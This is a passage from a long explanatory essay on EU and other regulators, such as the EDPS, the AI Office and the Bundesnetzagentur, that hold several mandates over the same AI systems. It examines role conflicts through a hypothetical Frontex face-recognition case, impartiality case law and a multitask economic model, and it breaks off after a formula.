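# When one regulator holds several mandates over the same AI systems

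## Which regulators hold several mandates over the same AI systems?

Governments have often given the job of regulating artificial intelligence to existing authorities, and some of these now supervise the same AI system under two or more laws. The clearest example is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that supervises the EU's own institutions. If an EU agency wants to use facial recognition software, the EDPS may have to examine the software before the agency uses it, police its use afterwards, and decide under a separate law whether the agency may collect the facial data at all.

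A mandate is the task and powers that one law gives to a public body. A capacity is the mandate under which the body acts on a given occasion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has one head and one name but several mandates, so anyone who receives a letter from it needs to know in which capacity it wrote, because that determines which powers apply. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), the EDPS's two-year plan for its AI work, includes a notice that the EDPS issued it as supervisor under the EU's AI law "and not in its role as data protection authority".

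The more familiar complaint about AI supervision is that too many separate bodies share it. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a survey by the law firm CMS, includes the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira among the bodies that check AI systems, and counts another 208 authorities that protect fundamental rights. Longinidou's *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?* describes how Spain created an AI agency, AESIA, alongside its data protection agency. Two such regulators may well contradict each other about a tool, but each has its own staff, files and decisions. Where one authority holds both mandates, the disagreement is between colleagues, if anyone voices it, and the authority already has the documents that AESIA would have to request.

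### The AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, grew out of product safety law. It treats AI systems as products, much like lifts or toys. The maker has to show that the product meets certain requirements, and inspectors check products on sale or in use. The Act bans a few practices outright. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses in numbered points, which the legislators used to divide the work between regulators: biometrics (1), critical infrastructure (2), education (3), employment (4), access to essential services such as credit (5), law enforcement (6), migration, asylum and border control (7), and justice and democratic processes (8).

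A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before its provider, the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, may sell it. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. For systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces a stricter rule for biometric systems. Their provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards, or common specifications that stand in for them. Otherwise a notified body, which is an outside examiner, must review the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

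A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give it full access to the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge conformity and has exhausted other ways of testing or found them insufficient.

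Only the Commission enforces the separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Much of the rest does not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. For now, an AI Act supervisor has its powers over high-risk systems but hardly any duties to enforce with them. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, except for two additions on sexual deepfakes and child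 abuse material, which started on 2 December 2026. Most other provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. Commentary written before the amendment gives the wrong dates and describes a much narrower Article 75, which covers what the Commission supervises.

Data protection law is older than the AI Act and fully in force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data by companies and most public bodies, and an independent data protection authority enforces it in each member state. Directive (EU) 2016/680 covers police and criminal justice. The EU's own institutions come under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, a near-copy of the GDPR that the EDPS enforces. The AI Act leaves all of these laws intact, so an AI system that processes personal data has to comply with both the AI Act and data protection law. Data protection authorities also oversee systems that are not high-risk,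 such as a simple chatbot, if they process personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) reported a significant increase in its dealings with AI products between 2021 and 2025, before the AI Act's high-risk duties applied in practice.

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, regulates online intermediaries. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates these services and is their main supervisor. Their providers must assess the risks their services create for society, reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. The assessment must cover recommender systems and built-in chatbots because they are part of the service.

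### The European Data Protection Supervisor

In March 2026 the head of the EDPS appeared before the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act. There Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, listed four roles:

- The EDPS is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies put into service or use.
- It is the notified body for certain high-risk systems intended for those institutions, namely remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.
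- It remains the data protection authority for the same institutions, including when they process personal data to develop or run AI.
- As an EU body it has to comply with the AI Act itself.

The last of these is a duty and gives the EDPS no power over anyone. But Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for all EU institutions that fall within the Act, except only the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. On that wording, the EDPS also supervises its own AI systems.

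Authorities that protect fundamental rights may ask a market surveillance authority for the documents it holds on a high-risk system, and the market surveillance authority must publish a list of these authorities. The EDPS's list for the EU institutions names the European Ombudsman, the authority for European political parties and foundations, and the EDPS itself. As data protection authority, the EDPS can therefore request documents from itself as market surveillance authority. Wiewiórowski told the working group that his office was considering new rules of procedure for dealings between the two roles and had already placed its AI work in a separate unit.

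The EDPS supervises around 80 institutions, and a voluntary survey in 2025 found more than a hundred AI systems in use or under development there. The high-risk uses were mostly in recruitment and staff management or in security, borders and justice. The EDPS calls some of the systems "hybrid", for example when member states supply the data and an EU agency runs the system. National and EU supervisors can both claim authority over these systems, and the EDPS expects to need legal clarification on where its own role ends.

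According to Wiewiórowski, many early commentators took the appointment of the EDPS as a hint that member states should also give AI supervision to their data protection authorities. Most states did not. He attributed this mainly to the scope of the market, since the EDPS oversees public institutions, whereas a national authority has to deal with toys, lifts and banks.

### The Commission and its AI Office

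The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models and for certain AI systems. The July 2026 amendment considerably widened the range of systems it covers. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two kinds of AI system. One is a system that runs on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. This includes an assistant sold by the company that trained the underlying model, but a company that rents someone else's model remains under its national authority.

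Four exceptions leave systems of this first sort with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- critical infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III;
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice, within point 8 of Annex III.

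The condition in the third exception presumably applies only to financial institutions. Article 74(6) deals only with those institutions, while police and border systems come under Article 74(8), so a literal reading would exclude police and border authorities from the exception entirely.

The second group consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. It does not matter who made the underlying model, and the four exceptions do not apply because they cover only systems built on a provider's own model. In both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If an employer buys the assistant, national authorities supervise how the employer uses it.

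A company might train a general-purpose model, turn it into a chatbot, and place the chatbot inside a social network that the Commission has designated as very large. The Commission then enforces the AI Act's rules on both the model and the chatbot, and supervises the network's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. Different Commission services handle the two laws, but one institution makes the decisions. The legislators wanted this, stating that the Commission should use its powers under both laws coherently and effectively, given how much harm such platforms can do.

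The AI Office is also responsible for the conformity assessment of any high-risk system it supervises that needs an outside assessment, although the Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies that act on its behalf. The Office may also run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises and advises on an AI system during development or testing.

The division of responsibility between the AI Office and the EDPS is not entirely clear. A recital in the amending regulation's explanatory preamble excludes from the Office's competence any system that EU institutions place on the market, put into service or use, but Article 75(1) has no such exclusion. If an EU agency subscribes to a commercial assistant that runs on its vendor's own model, the EDPS clearly supervises the agency. Which of the two supervises the vendor for that assistant is open to argument, because the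 Article points towards the AI Office and the recital towards the EDPS.

### National authorities

Double mandates are normal within the member states because of how the legislators divided enforcement. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the authority that inspects the product also becomes the AI Act's market surveillance authority, unless the state chooses another and ensures coordination. A medical device inspector, for example, enforces both laws on the same device. Machinery is now an exception because the July 2026 amendment moved it to the group of products whose own sector rules will take over the AI requirements.

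Germany has gone further by giving more of these mandates to one agency. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy networks, post and rail, announced on 29 July 2026 that it had become a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, as well as the country's single point of contact and central complaints office. The German implementing law, KI-MIG, gave it these tasks, which include supervising AI in radio equipment, critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers. An electricity network operator that uses AI as a safety component will therefore deal with the Bundesnetzagentur as both energy regulator and AI supervisor. The agency has also been Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act since 2024. However, the financial supervisor BaFin and the media authorities of the federal states remain responsible for AI in their own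 sectors, and an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles sensitive uses of AI by the state.

BaFin's position follows from Article 74(6). For high-risk systems that a regulated financial institution sells or uses, the national financial supervisor is the market surveillance authority, provided the system is directly connected with the financial services. A bank's credit-scoring model has such a connection. The same bank's software for sorting job applications probably does not, and in Germany it would fall under the Bundesnetzagentur. According to Recital 158 of the Act, reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the arrangement is meant to ensure coherent enforcement of AI law and financial law. CMS argues that regulating banking now requires regulating banks' use of AI. Member states may still name another authority if they ensure coordination.

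Article 74(8) makes a similar arrangement for the most intrusive state uses. It covers biometric systems for law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy, and everything in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III. For these, a member state must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, which mainly concern independence. When a biometric system intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs a notified body, the authority under Article 74(8) must take that role. A national data protection authority that accepts the appointment can therefore hold the same three mandates as the EDPS, but over its own country's police.

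Data protection authorities have lobbied for this work. Longinidou reports that their joint European board called them the natural choice for supervising high-risk AI, and that the Dutch authority, together with other Dutch supervisors, recommended itself as the main AI supervisor. Their arguments are reasonable, since they already know how to investigate algorithms and have the required independence. She also notes the objections that they are short of staff and that a merged role could blur the line between two laws with different purposes.

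### New York and Brazil

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, has two AI mandates. In July 2024 it set out how it expects insurers to test AI underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that put a new oversight office inside the department. From 1 January 2027, the amended start date, developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The first mandate covers insurers and the second covers model developers, so both apply when an insurer prices its policies with one of those models. According to the governor's announcement, the attorney general sues developers that fail to report or that make false statements, so the department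 does not hold the main sanction under the newer law.

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, now also enforces a child protection law. Under the general data protection law of 2018, it ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training generative models on Brazilian users' posts, and lifted the order the following month after Meta presented a compliance plan. A September 2025 statute on children and adolescents online added duties for digital services that minors are likely to use, and the government made the ANPD its enforcer. The agency can now act on a chatbot popular with teenagers under either law. Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, would add a mandate over AI itself. In the Senate's version, the ANPD coordinates a national system of AI supervision that includes the sector regulators. That would bring its position closer to the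 Bundesnetzagentur's than to the EDPS's.

### One face-recognition tool at an EU border agency

Suppose Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, buys a system from a private company. Cameras film people walking towards a border crossing, software compares each face with a watch-list, and an officer gets an alert when there is a match. Frontex is a realistic choice because the EDPS (2026) reported that it had audited large IT systems used by Frontex and other agencies in the field, and its staff have made study visits there to prepare for AI supervision.

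An AI system's classification determines the capacities in which a regulator acts. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of live face recognition at border crossings that compares camera feeds with stored templates. This use is high-risk under point 7 of Annex III. If only point 7 applied, the provider could assess its own system, but point 1 also applies if the tool performs remote biometric identification. The Commission does not consider identification remote when people are actively involved, for example by deliberately stepping up to a scanner. The Frontex tool films people on their way to the crossing, without their active involvement, so it also falls under point 1.

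Buying passport gates instead of cameras would remove the EDPS's certifying role. A gate only checks that the traveller is the person in the document, and Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, excludes that kind of verification from point 1. The Commission's examples also place travel document checks outside the part of point 7 that covers identification.

As notified body, the EDPS reviews the vendor and its system before the system goes into service. A vendor can normally choose any notified body, but it must use the EDPS for a system intended for an EU institution. The examiners review the vendor's quality management and technical documentation. They check what faces the vendor trained the software on, how often it is wrong and for whom, whether it keeps logs, and whether an officer can sensibly overrule it. A vendor that has fully applied the official standards can choose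 self-assessment instead, but this option is unavailable while the standards are missing.

As market surveillance authority, the EDPS examines the tool in use, and both Frontex and the vendor. It can ask whether the installed version is still the one that was assessed, whether officers check alerts or simply act on them, and what happened when the system failed. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to it. It can demand the training data, order corrections, have the system withdrawn and fine Frontex. It may have to investigate a system that its own staff approved.

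As data protection authority, the EDPS looks first at how the system affects travellers. To record each face, Frontex needs a legal basis under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 and the regulation that governs the agency. The EDPS will ask whether filming everybody is necessary to find the few people on the list, how long the agency keeps the faces that matched nothing, and how a traveller wrongly stopped can get the record corrected. These requirements don't depend on the AI Act's categories, so the passport gate gets the same scrutiny. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists its powers to ban the processing temporarily or permanently, fine the institution, or refer the case to the Court of Justice.

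The answers can differ. The software might pass under the AI Act because it is accurate, well documented and properly supervised, while Frontex has no lawful reason to store the faces of people who matched nothing. Or Frontex might have a sound legal basis but use software that is poor at recognising older people. That is first of all a defect under the AI Act, though data protection law also requires accurate data.

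In December 2026 only the data protection mandate covers the tool completely. As market surveillance authority, the EDPS can already act against prohibited practices. It asked all EU institutions to look for them before February 2025, and none reported any. Until 2 December 2027 there are no binding high-risk requirements for certifying or policing the cameras. If Frontex has the system running before then, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest for systems intended for public authorities. AI components of the EU's large border databases follow a separate timetable.

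| Body | Mandates that touch AI systems | Laws | AI-specific mandate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Data protection authority, market surveillance authority and notified body for EU institutions | Regulation (EU) 2018/1725; AI Act, Articles 74(9) and 43(1) | In force; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| European Commission, including the AI Office | General-purpose models; systems under Article 75(1); very large online platforms and search engines | AI Act; Digital Services Act | In force; high-risk duties still to come |
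| Bundesnetzagentur (Germany) | Telecoms, energy, post and rail; Digital Services Act coordinator; market surveillance authority | German sector laws; Digital Services Act; AI Act with KI-MIG | Since 29 July 2026 |
| National financial supervisors, such as BaFin | Financial supervision; market surveillance of AI directly connected with financial services | EU and national financial law; AI Act, Article 74(6) | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
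| National data protection authorities, where the state appoints them | Data protection; market surveillance of police, border and justice AI; notified body for some biometric systems | GDPR; Directive (EU) 2016/680; AI Act, Articles 74(8) and 43(1) | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Banks and insurers; oversight office for developers of the most powerful models | State banking and insurance law; RAISE Act | Start date 1 January 2027 |
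| ANPD (Brazil) | Data protection; protection of minors online | Data protection law of 2018; statute of September 2025 | Coordinating role in the Senate's version of Bill 2338/2023 |

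## Which roles conflict when one body holds them?

A regulator's roles can conflict in four ways. It may have to police a system it approved. If the EDPS certifies the Frontex cameras and later has to investigate them, for example, it has a stake in the result. A regulator may also promote a technology whose misuse it punishes, enforce two laws that require opposite things, or use AI under the rules it enforces. When two laws conflict, the regulator has no stake of its own, and one body may even handle the conflict better than two.

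### Approving a system and then policing it

EU product law normally gives the jobs of notified body and market surveillance authority to different organisations. The notified body is often a private testing company, and the market surveillance authority can find that the company was wrong. For biometric systems that EU institutions intend to use, the EDPS does both jobs. The EDPS admits in its plan for 2026–2027 that this "poses additional challenges", and promises functional separation, meaning different staff and procedures for each job, "when required".

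Suppose the high-risk duties already apply and the EDPS has certified the watch-list cameras after its examiners read the vendor's test results and found the error rates acceptable. Certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years. A year later, several Black travellers complain that officers keep pulling them aside because of false matches.

The market surveillance staff confirm that the software produces far more false matches for dark-skinned people, and then they have to explain why. The vendor may have changed the software after the examination. Frontex may be using it badly, for instance by setting the match threshold lower than the instructions allow. Or the software may never have met the requirements on accuracy and training data, and the examiners missed it. Only the last explanation puts the EDPS at fault, and it is the hardest to prove because the investigators have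 to reopen evidence that their colleagues accepted. Even an honest investigator could start with the vendor's update log and look no further.

If they conclude that the software was never good enough, Article 79 of the AI Act requires the authority to order the vendor to correct or withdraw the system within 15 working days at most. The authority must also inform the notified body, which in this case is itself. The examiners then have to suspend, restrict or withdraw their own certificate unless the vendor fixes the fault. If the EDPS also wants to fine Frontex, the agency will reply that it bought a system the EDPS had approved.

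The same conflict can make the regulator too strict. Examiners who know their own office will be blamed for a failure may ask for more tests than the law requires, and the delay costs the vendor money. Investigators may also treat the vendor harshly to show that the examiners were deceived.

The conflict doesn't arise for every system. The EDPS certifies only biometric systems, not the recruitment tools that many EU institutions use. Even for biometrics, it may issue few certificates once the official standards exist and providers can choose self-assessment.

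The AI Office has a similar pair of roles, but they are partly separated, because Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for outside assessments while notified bodies carry them out. Under Articles 75a and 75c, which the European Union added in July 2026, the Office can then inspect the company, order corrections and impose fines. Few systems will go through these assessments, since biometric systems are the only ones on Annex III that may need them, and national authorities still oversee most AI in regulated products.

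A company might train a general-purpose model and build a tool on it that infers the emotions of people who phone a call centre. The company applies to the Commission, the Commission picks a notified body, and the company pays that body directly. This arrangement puts the AI Office in a better position than the EDPS. If the tool later turns out to misread certain accents, the AI Office can say so without embarrassing its own engineers, because they never examined it.

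But the buffer has weak points. Because the notified body acted "on behalf of the Commission", the company will argue that the Commission approved the tool. The Commission can immediately withdraw the delegation from a body that performs inadequately. That makes the body easy to blame, and the Commission may then never ask whether it chose and supervised the body properly. The company may also struggle to find out what happened. Article 75d gives it access to the file but not to the Office's internal documents, and it is unclear whether a notified body's reports to the Commission would count as internal.

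### Promoting AI and enforcing AI law

When the Bundesnetzagentur became Germany's main AI supervisor, its president, Klaus Müller, described it as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". In the same statement, the agency announced a sandbox aimed at smaller companies and a service desk with an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level.

General help of this kind creates little conflict. An agency that publishes a risk calculator can still fine somebody who used it. Conflict arises when the agency has helped one particular company. Suppose a start-up spends a year in the sandbox with software that grades school exams, a high-risk use in the Bundesnetzagentur's own area. The agency's staff help to find and fix problems, then the agency writes an exit report. Under Article 57 of the Act, market surveillance authorities must take such reports positively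 into account. If pupils later complain that the software marks down non-native speakers, the agency has to judge a product it helped to shape, and the company can cite the agency's own report in its defence. Part of a sandbox's purpose, also under Article 57, is to speed products onto the market, so withdrawing the software would look like a failure of the programme.

The EDPS has a milder version of this problem. It calls its approach "pro-innovation" and has started a pilot sandbox, but it supervises public bodies and has no industry to build up.

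Some countries regard combining regulation with industry promotion as normal. Singapore merged its telecoms and media regulators in 2016 into the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which licenses and penalises operators and also develops their industry. IMDA includes the country's data protection commission and publishes voluntary frameworks and testing tools for AI. Its promotional role has not stopped it from punishing important companies. Its predecessor fined Singtel, then majority-owned by the state investor Temasek, S$6 million over a 2013 telephone exchange fire. But one fine is little evidence about cases that a regulator quietly drops, and a biased algorithm is much easier to overlook than an outage that customers notice.

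The Commission's position is more difficult because its other aims are so broad. In *A Regulator Caught Between Conflicting Policy Objectives* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Ilaria Buri notes that the Digital Services Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to be completely independent, but leaves supervision of the largest platforms to the Commission. The Commission is the EU's political executive, which also proposes and negotiates laws and pursues trade policy. Buri argues that it could hardly keep those agendas out of its enforcement decisions.

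Buri's best example is data transfers. The Commission twice decided that personal data was safe enough in the United States, and the Court of Justice struck down both decisions, in 2015 and 2020. Buri reads the Commission's decisions as the result of weighing trade against privacy. The Commission would then judge, as enforcer, whether American platforms endanger privacy, after making that trade-off itself. She found the same problem in the Commission's 2022 proposal to make providers scan private messages for child abuse material. Having proposed the scanning, the Commission might too readily accept it as a way for platforms to reduce risks under the Digital Services Act.

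Buri was writing about platforms before the AI Act was finalised, but her argument also applies to AI, since the Commission now enforces AI law against foreign model developers while trying to build up a European AI industry. Industrial policy could push it to treat foreign companies harshly, and trade policy could push it to be lenient. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) describes both risks. The think tank notes that the Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 under American pressure, and that Washington has since asked for concessions on digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs.

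Bruegel models the leniency problem as a simple game. When the EU enforces its rules, it gains B and the United States loses L. If the United States retaliates with tariffs, the EU loses D, which is larger than B. Normally the United States gains nothing from tariffs that also hurt its own economy, so the EU enforces and the United States does not retaliate. But if the United States can commit to retaliating every time, enforcement leaves the EU with a net loss of D − B, and the EU does better to stop. An agency that cares only about enforcement would ignore D and carry on, which makes the threat pointless, but the EU would still lose D if the United States retaliated anyway.

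There is little proof that any of this has happened. Bruegel found no evidence so far that the Commission has enforced its digital laws wrongly, and conceded that such evidence is hard to get, because an investigation that nobody opens leaves few traces. The nearest figures come from banking, where a 2019 study by Lambert, cited by Bruegel, found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. The study concerns outside pressure rather than a promotional mandate, though the two may well work in similar ways. Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act.

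### When two laws pull apart

To find out whether face recognition fails more often for some ethnic groups, a developer has to know which faces belong to which group. Data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, like health or religion, and prohibits its use unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act, another addition from July 2026, provides one. The provider of a high-risk system may use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet all of these conditions:

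- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job;
- technical limits on re-use and strong security, such as pseudonyms in place of names;
- strict control and documentation of who has access;
- no transfer to other parties, and no access for them;
- deletion once the provider has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first;
- a written record of why the data was necessary.

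The earlier version of the rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Organisations that use such systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now do the same if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to do so.

Suppose Frontex asks the EDPS whether it may test the cameras on images labelled by ethnic origin. As market surveillance authority, the EDPS should welcome the test and will want to check the result. As data protection authority, it has to ask whether synthetic faces would be good enough, and make sure that Frontex deletes the labelled images afterwards. After that, nobody can repeat the test. The ban on access by other parties is also hard to reconcile with the market surveillance authority's right to see the data sets behind a high-risk system. An inspector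 presumably isn't an "other party", but Article 4a doesn't settle this.

The new prohibition on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes creates a similar difficulty. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images needs adequate safeguards, and a recital suggests that providers who run the system themselves might track and report misuse, in full compliance with privacy law. Watching what users type more closely improves a provider's safeguards but weakens its position under data protection law. An app that makes intimate images lawfully must be able to show that the person depicted consented, which means keeping records about people's sex lives.

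In these cases the regulator has no past decision to defend or industry to please. Two separate authorities might give the company contradictory orders, one to monitor and one to stop. A single authority can work out one answer that satisfies both laws. The amended Article 2(7) does not let it sacrifice data protection to do so, because the AI Act affects data protection law only through Article 4a and Article 59, a sandbox provision. The risk is that the authority weighs the arguments in an internal meeting and publishes only the outcome, so outsiders never learn which argument it rejected.

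### A regulator that must follow its own rules

On the wording of Article 74(9), the EDPS inspects its own AI systems, but its plan for 2026–2027 does not discuss them.

How much this matters depends on what the EDPS uses AI for. Software that transcribes meetings raises hardly any conflict. A tool that sorts incoming complaints by urgency would raise more, because some complaints might be about the tool's vendor. EU institutions buy many of their AI tools off the shelf. If the EDPS uses the same commercial assistant as the agencies it supervises, an order to stop using that assistant would disrupt its own staff too, so it may hesitate to issue one, although it will also know the product better. Fining itself would be pointless, since the money would go to the EU budget, which also pays for the EDPS.

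The EDPS supervises the AI that the Commission uses and insists on its independence in doing so, but no equivalent body inspects the EDPS's own AI. The Court of Justice can annul EDPS decisions and the European Ombudsman can investigate maladministration, but neither tests AI systems.

### The legal tests of impartiality

The AI Act sets independence rules for both roles in the certifying conflict. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider and organise itself to safeguard its impartiality. Neither the body nor its staff may do anything that might conflict with their independence of judgement, consultancy in particular. Under Article 70, supervisory authorities must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The EDPS accepts that it must meet both standards. Because the Act itself gives the EDPS both jobs, the articles can only sensibly be read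 as requiring safeguards in how it does them, although Article 31, read literally, might bar an examiner from market surveillance.

The courts have said more about what such safeguards must achieve. In March 2019, the Court of Justice decided *August Wolff v Commission* (C-680/16 P), a case about a hormone cream called Linoladiol N. The Commission had severely restricted the cream's sale on the advice of the EU's committee on human medicines. The committee's main rapporteur, who led the drafting of the opinion, worked for the German medicines authority. That authority had refused to renew the cream's German licence, was still defending the refusal in court, and had started the EU review.

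The manufacturer won. According to Oppenhoff (2019), the law firm that represented it, the committee made an error of law because nobody could guarantee the rapporteur's impartiality, and the error undermined the Commission's decision too. The manufacturer did not have to show that the rapporteur was actually biased, because the right to good administration in the EU Charter requires a procedure with enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about impartiality.

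*Dubus* concerns punishment. The French Banking Commission supervised Dubus S.A., an investment firm in Lille. An inspector examined the firm in 1997 and returned in 2000. Based on his report, the Commission opened disciplinary proceedings, and its president sent the firm a letter with six accusations. The Commission's secretariat, which had run the inspection, then filed a written reply to the firm's defence. In October 2001 the Commission issued a formal reprimand. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected the firm's appeal.

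In *Dubus contre France*, the European Court of Human Rights (2009) treated the case as criminal in nature because it considered the maximum penalty rather than the one imposed. The Commission only reprimanded the firm, but could have struck it off the register or imposed a large fine. The firm therefore had a right to an independent and impartial tribunal.

The French government argued that the secretariat investigated and the Commission's members judged, and that the secretary general left the room before they deliberated. The court was not convinced, because the rules did not clearly separate prosecution, investigation and punishment. The Commission had decided to prosecute, drawn up the accusations and imposed the sanction, and the secretariat had carried out its inspections on the Commission's instructions. The court found a violation of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human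 Rights because the firm, Dubus, could reasonably feel that the same people had prosecuted and judged it.

### Would the EDPS pass these tests?

*August Wolff* fits the Frontex example better than *Dubus*. It covers ordinary administrative decisions, such as an order to withdraw a system, and it concerns an institution that had already taken a position on the product in question. If the EDPS orders the cameras withdrawn and the vendor goes to court, the vendor can argue that the investigators wanted to clear their own examiners by blaming the company. It would not have to prove that motive, only that the arrangements left room for legitimate doubt.

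The EDPS has two good answers. The German authority was in litigation with the manufacturer, whereas a body that once approved the vendor's product is not in dispute with it. And the medicines committee could have picked a rapporteur from another country, while Article 43 of the AI Act assigns certification to the EDPS alone. A court would therefore probably accept the double role itself and look at who did what. If an examiner who had signed the certificate also worked on the investigation, the EDPS would probably lose. Its separate AI unit doesn't solve this, because the unit is separate from data protection work but handles the EDPS's AI Act tasks both before and after certification.

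*Dubus* matters more for the AI Office, because the Office can impose heavy fines on private companies. The Office opens the investigation, sends its preliminary findings and takes the decision, much as the Banking Commission did. But Dubus could appeal only on points of law, whereas Article 75c gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over the AI Office's fines, so the Court can reassess the facts and change the amount. A full review can make up for a lack of independence at the earlier stage. Article 100, which covers the EDPS's fines on EU institutions, has no such clause, and a public agency like Frontex could not take a complaint to Strasbourg as Dubus did.

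Companies brought both cases because an authority had been too hard on them. A regulator that protects its own certificate will more often be too soft, which harms travellers but gives the company no reason to sue. Travellers can complain to the EDPS, but to force it to act they would first have to persuade a court that its inaction affects them directly enough to give them a right to sue. Impartiality law therefore protects them much less than it protects the vendor.

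### The case for combined roles

Both courts accepted that one body may have several roles. In *Dubus*, the Strasbourg judges accepted that the same authority may investigate and judge, depending on what each person did beforehand, and an earlier French case about a similar financial regulator had been decided in the authority's favour. When the Conseil d'État rejected the firm's appeal, it had similarly reasoned that a law may let one authority make rules, inspect and punish, provided that the accused can defend itself and the decision is impartial. The two courts disagreed about whether the separation of roles inside the Banking Commission was real.

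France's Constitutional Council takes the same general approach. Picart-Cartron (2026), in *AI and Personal Data Regulation*, describes the French data protection authority as both a guide for organisations and a judge of their violations. The authority answered 1,448 requests for advice in 2024, and it also imposes fines through a special committee. In 1989 the Council allowed an authority to combine such powers if the authority is independent and cannot take away anyone's liberty, and if the law protects constitutional rights. Article 70 of the AI Act similarly lets a member state give several tasks to one authority as long as that authority stays impartial.

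There are also practical arguments for giving both roles to one body. Few people can test a face-recognition system properly, and two bodies would compete for the same experts. Examiners who see how certified systems fail at the border will ask better questions when they certify the next one. A regulator that will have to answer for its own certificates also has a reason to issue them carefully, and a private testing company paid by the vendor may have less of one.

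These are good reasons to let the EDPS keep both jobs, but only if outsiders can check that the two are kept separate. France made such a separation after *Dubus* by moving bank supervision to a new authority with a separate sanctions committee. Revue Banque considered this reorganisation inseparable from the judgment's effect. The EDPS can easily assign different staff to certification and enforcement, but separating the roles at the top is harder because it has a single Supervisor. If that person signs both the certificate and the order to withdraw it, the vendor can make much the same complaint as Dubus did.

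## Does one mandate crowd out the other?

The EDPS could keep its examiners and investigators strictly apart and still do one of its jobs badly because the other takes most of the staff. This can happen without any bias or bad faith. Economic theory predicts it when the two jobs draw on the same people and outsiders can see the results of one much better than those of the other. Evidence from banking is more mixed, partly because a supervisor often learns things in one job that help with the other.

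### The multitask model

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They studied an employer, the principal, who gives several tasks to one employee, the agent. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. For a regulator, the legislature is the principal and the agency is the agent, and budgets, new powers and public credit take the place of pay.

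The agent chooses how much effort t to put into each task. This has a personal cost C(t) and brings the principal a benefit B(t). The principal cannot see effort, only a signal x = t + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². It pays a fixed wage β plus a reward α for each unit of measured performance. The agent dislikes risk, to a degree r. With several tasks, α is a list of rewards and Σ is the table of error variances, so the agent's payoff is worth:

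αᵀt + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

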